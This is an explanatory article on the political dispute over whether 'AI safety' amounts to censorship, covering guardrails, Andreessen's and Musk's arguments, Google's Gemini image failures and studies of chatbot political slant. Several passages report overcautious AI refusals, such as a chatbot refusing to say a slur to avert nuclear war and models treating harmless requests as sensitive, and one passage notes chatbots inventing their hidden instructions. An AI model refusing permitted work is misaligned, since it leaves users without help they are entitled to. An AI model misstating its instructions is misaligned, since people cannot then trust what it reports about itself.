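# "AI safety" as censorship: the political backlash against content restrictions in AI

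## What does "AI safety" mean, and how did rules on content come under it?

Since about 2023, critics of the AI industry, mostly on the American right or in parts of the technology business, have argued that "AI safety" is a respectable name for censorship. They say companies and experts who claim to protect the public from dangerous AI are in practice deciding which opinions, jokes and pictures people may get from a chatbot.

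"AI safety" has at least three meanings. In the catastrophic-risk sense, it means preventing AI from causing mass death or escaping human control, through its own behaviour or misuse. One example is testing whether a chatbot could help somebody build a biological weapon. In the fairness sense, it means preventing AI from treating people worse because of race, sex or similar traits. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) mentions a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. In the content sense, it means limiting what a system will say or depict, as when a chatbot declines to write slurs. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) compares the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people understand differently.

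### How guardrails work

A language model trained only to continue internet text will reproduce the abuse and falsehoods in that text. Companies therefore use training, instructions and filters, known as guardrails, to make the system refuse or alter some outputs.

The training relies heavily on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The company uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. If raters prefer a polite refusal to an insult, refusals become more common. The same goes for anything else the raters like or dislike.

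Written instructions take two forms. One is a long document that sets out how the system should behave and guides its training. *SpecEval* (2025) describes two examples, the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models and the "model spec" that OpenAI first released in May 2024. The other is the system prompt, text that the company places before the user's message and that the user usually does not see.

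Filters work alongside the chatbot. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that scan conversations for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags an exchange, the company can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt or, in limited cases, stop the answer.

The same engineering can handle requests that raise very different concerns, such as those for a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, a racist joke, and a picture of a doctor. Raters can mark down an answer that supplies the recipe, an answer that tells the joke, and a run of pictures in which every doctor is a white man. A written rule can forbid weapons instructions, discourage jokes that demean an ethnic group, or tell an image generator to vary the people it draws when the user has not described them. A filter can catch the recipe or the joke before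 it reaches the user, and can check the picture too. The recipe could contribute to mass death, the joke gives offence, and the picture raises a question about who appears as a doctor by default. For the picture, the guardrail changes the result instead of refusing the request, and the user may never learn that there was an extra instruction.

One reason the senses of "AI safety" get mixed together is that the same people and rulebooks often cover all of them. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs "risk assessments" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, "safety evaluations" on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm, and "bias evaluations", which include comparing the model's answers to prompts from opposing political sides. These correspond closely to the catastrophic-risk, content and fairness senses, and the company describes them all as the work of its Safeguards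 team. OpenAI's rulebook has a similar mixture. The rules listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include a ban on aiding violent extremism, a ban on hateful content about protected groups, and an instruction to "uphold fairness".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A request for help with a bomb falls under a hard rule. The chatbot avoids abuse by default, but a user who asks for a "roast", a string of comic insults, should generally get one. The company also concedes, as its critics have long insisted, that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is "inherently value-laden", and that a more intelligent model would not settle the matter.

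### How the term widened

Axios traces the phrase "AI safety" to about 2014, when researchers began to worry that an advanced AI might develop aims hostile to humanity. David Krueger, a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026) that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase around 2015. Krueger thinks they wanted to make their subject respectable by linking it to ordinary problems, such as self-driving cars that crash. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose five problems included systems that collect rewards by cheating and systems that fail when conditions change, but not offensive text. On this account, the people who feared catastrophe were the first to broaden the term, extending it to engineering problems.

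Research on bias developed separately, around software for policing, credit and hiring. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate the two fields were, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorted researchers by the keywords in their work and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of the links joined researchers in the same camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between camps. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, while engineers on the safety side find calls for justice hard to turn into code. This is poor evidence for a single movement with one political programme, though co-authorship among academics is weak evidence about decisions inside companies.

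Companies brought AI safety and content moderation together after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A chatbot could repeat falsehoods about vaccines or Barack Obama's birthplace. According to Axios, retraining the underlying models would have been slow and expensive, so firms patched them with guardrails. Internet companies already had "trust and safety" departments that wrote and enforced rules on what users could post. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, lists "content safety" separately in its table of risks and notes that content policies are specific to each system and its uses.

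Staff and methods from social media moderation moved into AI, and the disputes over moderation followed. The investor Marc Andreessen drew a parallel between social media moderation and AI safety in a 2023 essay. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) bases its argument on the same parallel, naming people who worked on online disinformation and later advised on AI.

In academic research, "safety" took on a different meaning. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and of the 2,182 they found, 8 mention race. They make the opposite complaint to conservatives, that "AI safety" has come to mean catastrophe and leaves out racial harm. They acknowledge that the result follows partly from their definitions, which assign most work on social bias in language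 models to ethics. Even so, eight papers is very few for a field that critics describe as diversity policy under another name.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025) give the fullest account of this widening in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of what harm-related words mean. A word can creep horizontally, to cover new kinds of harm, or vertically, to cover milder ones. "Bullying", for instance, once meant deliberate and repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It crept horizontally to adults at work and messages online, and vertically to acts that were neither repeated nor intended.

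Fearnley and Habli start their claim of creep from the definition of safety used in safety engineering, the discipline behind international standards for cars and industrial electronics. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. No useful system is free of risk, so even this definition requires a value judgement about what is "unacceptable", but the list of harms is short and most of them are physical.

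They find two horizontal additions to that baseline. One is systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring software or damage to democratic institutions. A discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, put bias and disruption to labour markets in the same scheme as misuse and loss of control. The other is existential risk, the danger that AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Both are new relative to safety engineering, which fits poorly with a common account in which AI safety truly means preventing catastrophe and fairness was added later.

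The vertical creep extends "safety" from injury and trauma to mood and emotional wellbeing. Once emotional wellbeing counts as health, offensive text can count as a safety failure, so rules on content can come under safety. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety tests to cover offensive language, hate speech and sexual content because of possible effects on users' mental wellbeing.

They see benefits in the wider concept. It pushes developers to consider how a system affects people when it is used, as well as its technical parts. It may also improve "safety cases", the structured arguments engineers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe, because developers would have to say exactly which harms they mean. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and a word that may end up meaning very little. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration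 from the 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague word also makes it easier for a company to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep mainly to the technology, since software that holds conversations with millions of people can do kinds of harm that a faulty brake cannot. They allow that political actors sometimes broaden such words on purpose, and they do not say whether the creep is good or bad on balance. Their evidence is largely quotations from reports and papers, which show that the broad uses exist but not how common each one is. What counts as creep also depends heavily on the baseline. Someone who started from Krueger's researchers of 2015 would count catastrophe as the core and fairness and content as the additions.

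### The quarrel over the word

The disagreement became public in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founders as Black. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, asked several people what "AI safety" should cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because the problems are different. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, preferred to drop the broad term and name the particular worry, such as deepfakes.

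Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the muddle a "purposeful confusion of terms" that benefits people preoccupied with diversity programmes, who he said are good at navigating bureaucracies. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias, many of whom scorn the idea of extinction risk, were broadening the word to end work on preventing extinction. Neither offered evidence of intent in the article, and the broader meaning can be explained without assuming any. Extinction researchers had their own reason to widen the term, and companies used the same tools and staff for everything.

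Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejected the premise. She says the founding work, done by academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams, "always included a broad definition of safety". In her account, the definition narrowed later, with Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, while American policy under the Biden administration kept the wider meaning and covered matters such as fraud against the elderly. She is right about the policy, since the remit of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed, ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Her claim that the definition was "always" broad is harder to defend. Albergotti writes that until recently people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields, and the co-authorship figures fit that description.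 Each party to the dispute can still cite a history in which its own meaning came first.

Albergotti sided with those who wanted a narrower definition, for practical reasons. He pointed out that the US agency responsible for workplace safety does not also police discrimination or retrain laid-off workers. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting that week told him of a more political worry that if content moderation and the prevention of bioweapons were both called "AI safety", conservatives might come to see both as "woke AI".

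People working on catastrophic risk had foreseen this. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the researcher Paul Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. Christiano defines alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. A solution would serve a developer who permits sexual content as well as one who forbids it. Christiano feared that if companies presented very cautious chatbots as triumphs of alignment, frustrated users would come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive". One reader replied that this was already happening. Stability AI had retrained an image generator on data without sexual images, and at least one person had bought hardware to train a replacement. Another reader complained that alignment now seemed to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics. In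 *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Stephen Casper accepted the warning about a backlash but argued that work on existential safety is not separate from work on present systems.

### What counts as censorship

Christiano thought that complaints about censorship by chatbots were overstated, and that the term better fit other current limits on speech. Whether a limit counts as censorship depends largely on who imposes it.

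State censorship is a government forbidding or punishing expression. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that authorities have cited safety, public security and public health to justify restrictions on speech. Suspicion of the word "safety" therefore has a basis. Such restrictions may also reach people through AI. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

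The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government, not a company's rules for its own product, and a company that keeps its chatbot from telling racist jokes doesn't stop people from telling them. Such rules can still be lopsided or clumsy, and how much they matter depends on how many alternatives people have. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, one participant argued that if only a few firms can afford to build leading systems, and those firms share an outlook, they could hold more cultural power than universities and the press do today. Christiano expected competition to prevent most of this, and thought that collusion to spread an ideology would probably be illegal if it put the companies' preferences ahead of their customers'.

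Government pressure on a company lies between the two. An official hints at an investigation, a lost contract or a new regulation unless the product changes, and the company then announces the change as its own decision. An outsider who sees only the new rule cannot tell whether the company chose it freely, so an accusation of government pressure needs evidence of what officials asked for and threatened. Vague laws make such pressure easier. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* observes that content rules often use broad terms. It adds that some see a further risk to free expression in having the European Commission, a political body, oversee enforcement of the European Union's AI Act.

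In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the free-speech lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) extends the objection to measures against catastrophic risk. Byrne describes the AI controls Yudkowsky wants as "draconian government control over speech and publication". On that view, a law against building dangerous systems raises a free-speech question even if it has nothing to do with slurs or diversity.

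## Who argues that AI safety is censorship, and does the argument hold?

The complaint spread widely in early 2023, when conservatives began posting screenshots of ChatGPT's refusals. The Washington Times (2023) described posts in which chatbots declined to give one side of disputes over climate change or gender identity. In one widely shared exchange, the bot refused to say a racial slur even if doing so would hypothetically save the world from nuclear devastation. The answer suggested that the bot had been trained to treat a slur as worse than anything else. The screenshots aren't evidence of how common such answers were, since people share the strangest ones and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.

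Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who by then owned Twitter, built on these complaints in an April 2023 interview, covered in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival*. He said he worried that ChatGPT's training was making it politically correct, which he called "simply another way of saying untruthful things", and promised a truth-seeking rival called TruthGPT. In May 2024 he told an audience at the Milken Institute that AI "should not be taught to lie". Axios credits him with leading the effort to make "AI safety" mean removing guardrails.

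Musk told Carlson that AI could destroy civilisation and, as Fortune (2023) noted, argued for regulation in the same interview. He had also joined other technology executives in calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In his view, training an AI to be politically correct teaches it to deceive, and a deceptive AI could lead to disaster. He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would probably spare humans because they are an interesting part of it.

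Much of this argument is shaky. A chatbot does not assert anything false by declining to tell a joke. It does if it misstates a fact to avoid giving offence, but Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) observed that the interview contained no detailed examples. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman disputes the premise, arguing that chatbots usually summarise expert opinion on climate and economics fairly well, and that Musk often mistakes a reasonable description of reality for political correctness. Krugman's argument works for questions with an expert consensus, but not for questions of taste or value, such as which groups a chatbot may joke about. Somebody has to settle those, and the experts consulted for *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023) doubted that Musk would be neutral. An AI's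 curiosity about humans would also not ensure that it left them alone, since scientists experiment on laboratory mice they find interesting.

### Andreessen's argument

The fullest version of the case came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early browser company Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He published it in June 2023 on the website of the firm, which goes by a16z. Alarm about AI in Washington, which he called a "hysterical freakout", had prompted him to write it, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, takes five feared risks in turn. The censorship argument comes under the risk that AI will ruin society by producing "harmful" output. It has four steps:

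1. Rules on social media began with extreme content and widened. Once a company had a system for removing a slur or an obvious falsehood, officials and activists pressed it to remove more and more.
2. The same kind of people, with the same worries about hate speech and misinformation, now want rules for AI.
3. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so that people do most things through it.
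4. Whoever decides what AI may say will therefore have great power over what people think, far more than social media moderators ever had.

Andreessen concedes that any service that produces speech, including AI, will have some restrictions, because every country makes some content illegal and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. He objects to the people who draw the line and to the pressure on them to keep moving it.

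Andreessen explains their motives with an idea from economics called "Baptists and Bootleggers". During Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from regulations that only large companies can afford to follow. He suspects that salaried researchers and campaigners are bootleggers too, and predicts that the bootleggers will get what they want, as he thinks the big banks did from the financial reforms of 2010.

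He admits that attacking people's motives does not answer their arguments. The same scheme fits him, since his firm invests in AI startups and would profit from light regulation. Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, treated the essay as an investor's search for a new story after the cryptocurrency boom collapsed, but that doesn't refute his argument either.

### Is the slope slippery?

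Andreessen writes that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He has some standing to say so, since he sits on Meta's board and links to the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave to journalists after buying Twitter. Those documents include requests from officials to take down posts, so the pressure he describes was real.

Pressure for more content restrictions does not always succeed, though, and a change of owner or political climate can evidently lead a company to loosen the ones it has. Andreessen allows for "certain exceptions", which *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) identifies as Twitter and the newsletter service Substack. Musk had by then reversed many of Twitter's earlier moderation decisions and let Donald Trump back on. Meta followed in January 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme in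 the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration.

American law has moved in the same direction over a longer period. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed leaflets against the draft. Since 1969 it has protected even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Courts enforced this narrowing of the restrictions on speech, but no court does the same for a company's content policy. This is a point in Andreessen's favour, because a company can widen its rules without having to justify them.

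His acceptance of bans on child pornography and incitement is a bigger problem for his argument. If every system for restricting content inevitably leads to censorship of opinion, then those bans will too, and no service can avoid it. If those bans can stay limited, then it is possible to restrict some content without censoring opinion, and the dispute is about where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

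He also said little about AI itself. His essay, Gordon noted, gave no specific example of censorship by an AI company going too far. By December 2024 he was making a different and stronger claim. UnHerd (2024) quotes him as saying that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning and that the errors of Google's Gemini image generator were "100% intentional". On that account, the companies had learned from social media and censored from the start, rather than sliding into it gradually. A claim about intent needs evidence of what people inside the companies meant to do, which the history of social media cannot provide.

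### Who would control the answers?

The claim that the same people moved from social media to AI is partly right, since trust and safety departments did take on AI work. Andreessen also puts the supporters of restrictions on both in one narrow class of "coastal elites". But people in the same class can still disagree about what a chatbot should refuse and whether its refusals matter much.

Andreessen's forecast that people will do most things through AI is plausible, and it makes the argument urgent. In the Free Press interview that UnHerd quotes, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. Newspaper readers know that their paper has editors and can buy another, but someone who asks an assistant to summarise the news, draft a letter and help with a child's homework may never notice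 what it leaves out.

But AI could be used to control thought only if people had few alternatives, and elsewhere in the same essay Andreessen expects many. He says that AI is "like air", that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and papers, and that companies will compete furiously to put it in everyone's hands. If he is right, no small group could decide what AI tells people, because users who disliked one chatbot's behavior would switch to another.

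The two halves of the argument are consistent only if something blocks competition. Andreessen thinks regulation would do this, because licences and compliance costs would leave only a handful of approved companies, which officials could then pressure to restrict what their systems say. This makes the argument coherent but much narrower, since the danger comes from content rules combined with a cartel. In an open market, a single company's overcautious chatbot is a nuisance to its customers but little threat to free thought.

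### Does Andreessen confuse the senses of safety?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that June, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, that Andreessen conflated the fear of AI takeover with the wish to police what AI says. Andreessen's essay, however, lists extinction and "harmful" content as separate risks and answers each separately. According to Andreessen, people who feared that AI would literally kill everyone used the term "AI safety", while people worried about social harms used "AI alignment". He notes that the first group disliked the shift to "AI alignment" and had proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a replacement for their own term.

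Andreessen's history of the terms is wrong. Researchers worried about catastrophe had long used "alignment" for their own technical problem. Christiano used it that way six months before Andreessen wrote, when he warned that people would confuse alignment with making chatbots inoffensive. Research on bias also developed separately from the movement concerned with extinction, though Andreessen writes that concern about harmful content "branched off" from it.

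Patel's charge fits what Andreessen says about people better than what he says about risks. He lumps the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" into a single profession whose members "are paid to be doomers". This treats someone who tests whether a model can help make a virus and someone who writes rules about slurs as colleagues with the same motive. A reader could easily conclude that an argument against the rules about slurs also discredits the virus testing.

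The censorship argument does not hold. Even if every step were sound, it would have no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control, and testing for that suppresses nobody's opinion. Andreessen answers the extinction fear with different arguments. He says that AI is mathematics and code under human control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. His demand for a test is fair. His point about life is weaker, since a chess program wins without being alive, and whether people would keep control of a much more capable system is still in dispute. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture firm that invests in AI, agreed with everything he wrote about the benefits but objected that he had dismissed the risks and labeled the people who raised them.

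Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, including with bioweapons. His remedies are to enforce the laws that already forbid such acts and to use AI for defence, including biological defence. But prosecution is a poor remedy for an engineered epidemic because it comes after people have died. A filter that withholds instructions for making the pathogen would act earlier. It restricts what an AI says, but it seems to belong with the near-universal prohibitions Andreessen has already accepted. The free-speech case against measures on catastrophic risk needs another basis, such as Byrne's objection that controls on AI systems are controls on publication.

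### Safetyism

Critics who think that rules against offensive content and fear of catastrophe stem from the same error often call it "safetyism". The lawyer Greg Lukianoff and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt popularized the word in *The Coddling of the American Mind* (2018), a book about American universities. They meant a culture in which people treat safety as sacred and refuse to trade it off against anything else. They argued that students and administrators had stretched "safety" to include emotional comfort, then used it to justify cancelling speakers and attaching warnings to books.

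The book's reasoning depends on the idea that young people need some adversity, as an immune system needs germs. Lukianoff and Haidt illustrate this with a peanut allergy trial, in which 17% of children whose parents kept them away from peanuts developed an allergy, compared with 3% of those who regularly ate peanut products. They argue that protecting students from upsetting ideas similarly leaves them less able to cope.

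Opponents of AI restrictions use "safetyism" both for chatbots that refuse or lecture and for laws that would slow development because of remote dangers. The term fits the chatbots rather well. The refusal to utter a slur to prevent a nuclear war is a near-perfect example of treating a value as beyond trade-offs. Refusals can also do harm that the person writing the rule may not see, as when a novelist cannot get a convincing villain or a nurse cannot get a straight answer about overdoses. Treating adults as if a rude sentence will injure them stretches the meaning of "safety" in the way that Fearnley and Habli call vertical creep.

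Companies often restrict their systems to avoid bad publicity, though, and may do so without caring whether their users are fragile. Gordon recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after it began producing racist abuse, and writes that companies limit their systems to avoid a dangerous "or at least embarrassing" result.

The comparison fails for catastrophic risk. Children grow stronger from a little adversity because they survive it, but people can't build resistance to a pandemic that kills them. Lukianoff and Haidt did not object to physical safety, and they counted the fall in childhood deaths from accidents as a triumph. A student who attends a disturbing lecture also chooses to take that risk, whereas someone who releases a pathogen imposes the risk on everyone else without their consent.

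The argument's remaining valid point is that caution can do harm. Andreessen (2023) makes this point in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* without using the word "safetyism". He criticizes the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe. He blames the principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power, and considers this perhaps the West's worst mistake in his lifetime. Nuclear power is a good example of the harm caution can do, but it doesn't settle whether AI is more like a reactor or a nuclear bomb.

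### How the complaint joined accelerationism

Andreessen's manifesto, published in October 2023, linked the complaint about speech to a broader belief in accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He adds that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls this a form of murder.

The best-known version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began in 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on extinction risk. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the physicist Guillaume Verdon as the person behind the leading e/acc account, @BasedBeffJezos. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses the movement's "thermodynamic roots". Its founders held that matter tends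 to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life, markets and machine intelligence all continue this process, and that people should help it along. The last step doesn't follow from the physics, because a process that uses a lot of energy, such as a forest fire, can still be harmful.

Andreessen's manifesto lists its "patron saints" alphabetically, starting with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, both e/acc writers. It also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". A few lines later he adds "speech control and thought control" to his list of enemies.

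In June, Andreessen had treated extinction and harmful content as separate risks and rebutted each. His October manifesto merged these senses of safety by presenting them as names for one campaign, so he no longer had to rebut them separately. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that his own firm has a written code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board he sits, employs a large trust and safety staff. Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, but Meyer (2023) rejected that claim in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

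People can oppose content rules without wanting faster AI development. In 2023, Musk wanted fewer content rules and slower development. In August 2024, he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm but did not regulate political opinions. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it.

### The 2024 campaign

Commercial interests were more visible by the summer of 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, announced that a16z would defend startups in politics, and gave six examples of government hostility to them:

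- investigations and threats against blockchain companies
- similar treatment beginning for AI
- pressure on banks to drop disfavoured startups
- obstacles to selling a startup to a large company
- government purchasing that favours established suppliers
- a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not yet sold

None of these is about what a chatbot may say. The two men also wrote that they would support or oppose politicians "regardless of their positions on other issues", which on its face rules out free speech as a reason for their choices. Tech Policy Press ran a mocking reply that presented the programme as a list of things good for the two men's investments.

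Eleven days later Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), that compared the candidates on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. Their stated case was mostly about business. Andreessen's worry about speech can still be sincere, since he had set it out at length a year before the endorsement and has kept returning to it. But someone motivated by free speech would oppose any government that tried to dictate a chatbot's opinions, including a friendly one, whereas an investor could accept that if the rules on building and selling AI stayed light. The firm's later policy work leans towards the investor's concern. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) argue for regulating harmful uses of AI and not the development of models.

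The Republican Party adopted the language of free speech without prompting from the investors. Defense One (2024) reported that Trump had promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The party's platform, which delegates adopted the day before the podcast endorsement, also promised to repeal the order. It said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology and called instead for "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) remarked that Trump had not explained what human flourishing meant. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the passage an unsurprising backlash, but the reason he gave was not about speech. He said the White House should not have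 tried to make AI law by decree.

The charge of censorship didn't fit Biden's order well. The order had led to guidance on how federal agencies use AI for things such as government benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. Conservatives could reasonably call those parts left-wing, but they concern safety in the sense of fairness, not content restrictions. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, including results on whether the models could help with biological weapons. The promise to repeal the whole order in the name of free speech applied to that requirement too.

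## What went wrong with Gemini's images, and are chatbots politically slanted?

In early February 2024, Google enabled its Gemini chatbot to draw people. On 21 February, users of X, formerly Twitter, began posting the results. Gemini had drawn America's Founding Fathers, colonial figures and the pope as people of colour, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. In one notorious case, a user asked for a German soldier of 1943 and got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users could not get it to draw a white man. Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

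Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Google designs its image tools to "reflect our global user base" and that historical requests needed more nuance. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, apologised for images that were "embarrassing and wrong". Google began restoring the feature that August, at first for paying customers.

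### What Google admitted

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults. The first was in the tuning that made Gemini show a range of people. Google reasoned that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want every picture to show the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as the signers of the Declaration of Independence, which explains the Black founders. The second fault was that the model had grown more cautious over time than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which explains at least some of the refusals. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

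Many users concluded that Gemini was secretly adding words such as "diverse" or the names of ethnic groups to their requests before passing them to the image model. Some posted screenshots in which the chatbot seemed to confirm this, but a chatbot asked about its hidden instructions may make them up. The theory is consistent with the pictures, and rewriting requests is an easy way to get variety. In his apology, Raghavan mentioned only "tuning", which could mean rewriting, training or both.

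The episode does reflect Google's values, because the company had decided that pictures of unspecified people should vary by race. Krawczyk defended that decision while the complaints were still coming in. People disagree about whether that approach is fair, and Google chose it for its users without telling them at the time.

Google intended Gemini to show a variety of people, but the use of that variety in historical scenes looks like a rule applied without exceptions. Andreessen's later claim that the errors were "100% intentional" doesn't distinguish between the two. The failure doesn't prove that Google wanted to falsify history. Nobody campaigning for diversity has asked for more Black Nazis, and a company trying to rewrite the past would be unlikely to start with them. But the failure does suggest a blind spot, because a few minutes of asking for white people, or for medieval kings,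 would have exposed both faults. Either nobody at Google tried this before the launch, or somebody did and the company released the feature anyway.

### Measuring political slant

Pictures of soldiers reveal little about how a chatbot answers questions on taxes or abortion. The oldest way to study a chatbot's political slant is to give it the political quizzes people take. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 of these quizzes to 24 chatbots, ten times each. On the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the chatbots averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social questions, which is moderately left-wing and libertarian. Most of the other quizzes gave similar results, but the Nolan Test put most of the chatbots in the centre. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have repeatedly found the same lean.

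The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without saying which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Democrats' agreement is more telling, because Republicans might be expected to complain of bias. Google's models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived.

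The companies then published tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

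On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions biased the answers more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But that total includes responses with recipes and computer code, so the estimate is little help in judging how ChatGPT answers questions about political topics such as immigration.

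Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for help with opposite sides of one topic, such as essays arguing for each party's health policy, and a model scored well if it helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude graded the responses, but GPT-5 also graded a sample and agreed with Claude 92% of the time. A bigger problem is that Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt asking for even-handedness and gave GPT-5 and Gemini none.

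### The tests of 2026

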